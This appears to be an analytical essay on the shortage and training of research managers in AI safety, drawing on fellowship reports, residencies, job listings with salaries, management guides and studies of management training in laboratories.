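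*New talent is coming to AI safety* used AI to take notes in interviews and to help edit the text, both jobs that a personal assistant might once have done. AI has also created work for recruiters, who now receive CVs tailored so closely to the advertisement that they cannot be genuine. One recruiter spoke to applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. According to the hiring review, fellowship staff remain very sceptical of letting AI judge CVs, though some use it to reject the most obvious mismatches.

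AI agents are a new source of competition for human assistants. In the earlier example, *V* = 20, *v* = 1 and a human assistant provides a 10% gain. If agents alone could provide a 6% gain, the human would add only the remaining 4%, or 0.8, which is less than the 1 from doing research. But agents also make researchers more productive. If they double the principal's output to 40 and raise the helper's to 1.5, the assistant adds 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 from doing research. The better choice depends on whether agents help the best researchers more than they help everyone else.

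Teichman's interviews give some reason to think they do. Teams at leading AI companies reported that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers got far more out of these agents than juniors did. The seniors noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and built on it until someone had to rewrite it.

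80,000 Hours argued in January 2026 that delegating work to AI makes experienced managers more necessary, because someone has to check what the AI produces, teach colleagues to use it, and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. Teichman's example supports the point about checking, but it was senior engineers who checked the work well. A research manager who leaves technical questions to a mentor could not have done it. The example suggests that automation worsens the shortage of senior supervisors, but it provides little evidence about the shortage of managers who coach and coordinate.

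It may even reduce the need for research managers. Those at MATS and ERA spend much of their time on juniors, and the organisations Teichman interviewed expected to want fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. The same organisations expected skill with people and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable, so research managers with both skills may be in greater demand, though they may have fewer fellows to look after.

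## How research managers are trained, 2024 to 2026

In MATS's 2024 report, yams and colleagues argued that targeted training for Amplifiers, such as research managers, "might be unnecessary". They considered management skills plentiful outside AI safety, and thought these skills transfer fairly well between fields and mostly develop through ordinary work. An Amplifier would improve by taking on more responsibility, perhaps with some coaching or a management course. To learn about AI safety itself, they could take AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, or ARENA, a more ambitious technical one.

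Too few of these people were arriving, however, so the report suggested that AI safety organisations could try harder to recruit managers from other fields, or teach management to people already committed to AI safety. For its own programme, MATS decided only to avoid choices that would select strongly against Amplifiers.

The report gives some support to each remedy. Organisations had already had success in hiring outsiders, which favours recruiting. But non-technical staff do their jobs better if they understand the research and the people doing it, and yams and colleagues suspected that people with this understanding tend to have weaker soft skills. If so, hardly any recruits arrive with both, and nearly all need some training.

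One of the report's writers said in the comments that many organisations get around the problem by promoting managers from among staff who have been there for more than a year. The writer added that organisations can also split the job to make it easier to fill, as Google DeepMind did when it separated people managers from research leads. The same writer estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, and is worth 2.5 to 5 employees if the organisation could not otherwise have hired them. Even an expensive course would be worthwhile if it produced one such manager, though the estimate is a rule of thumb and assumes the extra Iterators are there to hire.

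### Whether outsiders can do the job

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) is much less optimistic about outsiders. It comes from Kairos, which runs talent programmes in AI safety, and Constellation, which has a shared office for the field in Berkeley. They distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as programme and talent management. An experienced professional can do hard ops without knowing AI safety, but soft ops requires enough knowledge of the field to notice opportunities an outsider would miss. Research management is on neither list but seems closer to soft ops.

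According to a post announcing a training programme, non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants but at most five with the necessary commitment, knowledge and general competence. That figure comes from the writers' own experience and anecdotes from other organisations. A commenter who ran educational programmes had also struggled to hire from outside. The commenter's organisation found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done, and later ran volunteer days for this purpose.

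Some outsiders do get hired. Joping Chai, who spoke on the 2026 panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, had worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's public service before joining Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London. But Chai's job there, managing people and operations, is mostly hard ops, so the example fits the distinction.

Employers of research managers disagree about how much a candidate must already know. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that runs fellowships in Massachusetts, is fairly open to candidates from other fields. Its *Research Manager, AI Safety* (2026) asks for people who have done substantial analytical work themselves, whether in academia, policy, consulting or industry, and can tell a solid research plan from a vague one. Previous involvement in AI safety helps but is not required. Maite, CBAI's director of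 operations, specifically invited people from research coordination, teaching and programme management. CBAI's *Research Manager, AIxBio* (2026), for a second post, does not require candidates to specialise in AI and biosecurity, but they must know enough to discuss the fellows' work.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, preferred research experience but did not require it in its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* (2026). ERA's *AIxBio Research Manager(s)* (2025) was stricter and expected candidates to have connections in the field already. Principles of Intelligence, which runs the PIBBSS fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, wanted someone who could support technical projects in its winter programme in Cape Town. It accepted informal experience of supporting researchers but required machine learning knowledge.

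| Post | Experience | Knowledge of the field | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBAI, AI safety | Research or similar analytical work | Familiarity with catastrophic AI risks | $100,000–145,000 |
| CBAI, AI and biosecurity | Research or policy work | Enough to discuss fellows' projects | $100,000–115,000 |
| GovAI, AI governance | Research experience preferred | No separate requirement | £83,000–105,000 |
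| Principles of Intelligence, AI safety | Day-to-day support of researchers | Fluency in machine learning | $6,000–9,000 a month |
| ERA, AI and biosecurity | Strong background in biosecurity or AI safety | Deep understanding and existing connections | $59,500–93,000 |

ERA has the strictest field knowledge requirements in the table and the lowest minimum salary. Its post was remote and open to candidates worldwide, so the salaries are not directly comparable, but a job that requires more knowledge and pays less is harder to fill.

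None of these employers asks for a qualification in research management. CBAI, GovAI and Principles of Intelligence pay candidates to do a sample of work. CBAI's task might be to comment on a research proposal or design part of a programme. This lets a teacher or consultant show ability that their CV does not prove. CBAI also tells applicants who mainly want to lead their own research that they may want to wait for a different job, because a manager's success is what the fellows accomplish.

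### Residencies and workshops

No public programme seems to train research managers specifically. The closest is the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation launched in April 2026 for generalists, including programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff. They argued that junior researchers can prove themselves in research fellowships, but that generalists had no equivalent and organisations would not trust them with important jobs untested.

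*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes a residency in Berkeley that was planned for 15 to 30 people and drew 27. It ran from 15 June to 28 August and provided a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing project proposals, then carry out a project alone or in a group. They had a budget, seminars and mentors from AI safety organisations, and some could continue for another three months. The organisers hope to place most of those looking for work in full-time jobs within a year of the programme's end, so it can't be judged against that target until August 2027.

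Residents built recruitment databases, organised events and supported university groups, among other things. None of the projects in that account consisted of coaching researchers. Two residents became chiefs of staff, a role closer to the assistant's. Eliana Du worked for Nicole Ross, who leads Constellation's events and visitors team. Du helped with emails, a search for a chief executive and other tasks meant to make Ross more effective, and reported learning a lot about how to get more done. Matt Handzel spent most of his time recruiting for an organisation that Jeff Alstott was starting.

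Joe Hajj's project was the closest thing to a course for research managers. He interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, wrote a curriculum based on their difficulties, and, with his adviser Max Dalton, began piloting workshops on managing people. Hajj found that new managers typically receive no training and learn through trial and error, occasional mentoring or scrambling for resources. This is in some tension with the 2024 view that ordinary work is enough training. People can learn to manage this way, but their early mistakes hurt the researchers they manage.

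Two other residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, worked on the first of MATS's remedies. Their Lateral Workshop, planned for three days in September 2026, was for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. It offered talks, small discussions and introductions to organisations. Participants would already have managed people elsewhere, so they mostly lacked contacts and an understanding of the field.

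### Practice and contract posts

Most routes into research management consist of doing some of the work. A research manager at MATS recommends becoming a mentor on Algoverse's AI research programme as the best part-time preparation. Algoverse's mentors manage people and projects and comment on research ideas and conference submissions. They need not be technical experts, because separate principal investigators fill that role. Algoverse gives mentors training at the start, a detailed written guide and weekly check-ins on how they are doing. This training is for Algoverse's own mentors, but much of it covers what a research manager does.

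The same manager's second choice is a teaching assistant's post at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses. Assistants there explain technical and governance topics, lead discussions and give career advice. Similar posts at ARENA, and managing an intern in an ordinary job, also helped. The manager thinks people can learn about AI safety and project management, but that enjoying helping others seems innate. If so, workshops will do little for people who would rather do the research themselves, and part-time work is useful for testing temperament as well as for learning.

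Some employers offer a trial or a more junior post first:

- GovAI may appoint promising applicants who are not ready for the full job as research management associates. Its research managers get £5,000 a year for professional development.
- Principles of Intelligence offers its Cape Town contract, which amounts to about five months of full-time work, as a trial for a permanent job.
- *Research Manager, AI Governance* (2026), a London listing with an AI-generated summary, is for a part-time post open to early-career researchers or "operators", who would look after 8–14 fellows and might continue full-time.

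In May 2026, a researcher who had managed six groups on a fellowship called MARS argued that a contract of this kind can also help people who intend to remain researchers. Someone who has done some technical AI safety research but has not yet found a full-time job could spend three months either as a fellow on one project or managing five groups, each with a mentor and three or four fellows. The manager sees how five mentors work and how five teams succeed or fail, and a fellow would need more than a year of successive projects to see as much. The manager also practises setting priorities and dividing up work, skills they will need if they ever lead a group.

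The manager also gains contacts and a stronger CV. By the end, they know five mentors and 15–20 fellows, some of whom will go on to work at AI safety organisations. Having managed five teams that published papers would help with applications for senior research posts and, to a lesser extent, ordinary ones.

The writer warned that the comparison was not meant to be fair. It focuses on overlooked advantages of managing, covers the fellow's side briefly, and leaves out internships and independent research. Managers make no progress on their own research, may lose momentum on existing projects, and can find the work emotionally taxing. Someone without a first-author paper at a leading conference should probably get one before becoming a manager. Fellowships often serve as internships, so fellows also have a chance of a job with their mentor. One mentor who has supervised a person's research for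 three months may be more useful to that person than five who know them as an organiser.

A manager who watches five projects learns how teams get stuck, but not how to get a stalled experiment working again, which fellows learn by doing the research themselves. The argument is therefore strongest for people who can already do research and want to lead it.

The route is weaker as a plan for supplying the field with managers, because it assumes the contractors will return to research. If three-month contractors filled all of the roughly 85–105 fellowship posts estimated earlier, the field would need 340–420 contracts a year, and most fellows would have a beginner as a manager. Some of ERA's fellows had already complained that their managers were too junior. The route does more for the shortage if a good share of contractors stay in management. The writer was considering staying. Another researcher,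 who took a job running a Cambridge AI safety group and expected to return to research after a year, found some of the management more enjoyable.

### What the guides teach

Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, has a written guide to research management that outlines a manager's responsibilities. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes weekly duties much like those at ERA. Pivotal was then recruiting managers for AI safety and biological defence.

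A guide that Tilman Räuker wrote with Futerman at ERA, before moving to Pivotal, covers the same kind of job in more detail. They drew partly on *Managing to Change the World*, a handbook for managers, and partly on what ERA's managers had found useful. They warn new managers against fitting management in between other commitments, and recommend coaching in four steps. The manager and researcher agree on a result and a date, look for resources, and make a plan. The researcher then acts on the plan and reports back each week. They also advise managers to prepare an agenda for every meeting and to ask each fellow at the start how they like to work, because needs vary widely.

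They also distinguish fellowships from permanent research jobs. A manager in a permanent post has to keep staff satisfied for years and fit their projects into the organisation's agenda. Both matter less over the 8–12 weeks of a fellowship, but a fellowship manager must often find the fellow a mentor before the programme begins. Managing fellows is therefore incomplete preparation for managing an organisation's research team.

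Advice also conflicts on how closely to manage. Räuker and Futerman recommend short tasks with short deadlines to create urgency. Another writer on research management heard of a technical manager in London who made researchers write down their goals every morning, report on them every evening, and prepare slides for a weekly meeting. The team was unhappy, and the writer concluded that too much structure can suffocate researchers. Some of ERA's fellows praised a hands-off manager, while others wanted more reminders of their original goals. Managers can start with a guide, but they probably have to learn from the people they manage how closely to manage them.

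### Whether management training helps scientists

Nobody appears to have tested whether training AI safety's research managers improves the research. Economists have begun to study a similar question in university laboratories, partly with money from the Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science. In 2023 the foundation gave Solène Delecourt at Berkeley $250,000 to evaluate how a management course for scientists affects their productivity and well-being, but no results seem to be public.

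A larger Sloan Foundation grant, of $883,622, went to Daniela Scur at Cornell for a survey of how laboratories are run. Her team chose biomedical laboratories first because they are expensive, fairly similar to one another and organised in teams. It plans to survey 2,500 laboratories eventually, and will use the results to design and test leadership training. The project starts with a survey because, according to World Management Survey's *Management in Scientific Labs*, knowledge of how laboratories organise their work is still largely anecdotal.

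A pilot at Harvard Medical School found preliminary evidence that, compared with the people running or working in their laboratories, the scientists in charge often did not know which management practices were in place and overestimated the quality of those practices. This is a reason to distrust any evaluation that asks only the trained managers whether they have improved.

Akerlof, Garg and Stegmann (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Management and Leadership Training for PIs*, registered a separate pilot trial that allows for the problem. Laboratory heads receive online training, mostly short videos, on topics such as delegation, conflict, coaching and recruitment. The researchers survey the heads and their staff before and after the training. The training was due to start in September 2025, and the trial does not seem to have public results yet either.

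A good result in any of these studies would support teaching delegation and feedback to research managers, as Hajj's workshops may do. It would be weaker evidence for training outsiders this way, because the head of a laboratory already knows the science. Employers' paid work tests are probably the best evidence anyone is now collecting on whether an experienced manager can learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks.
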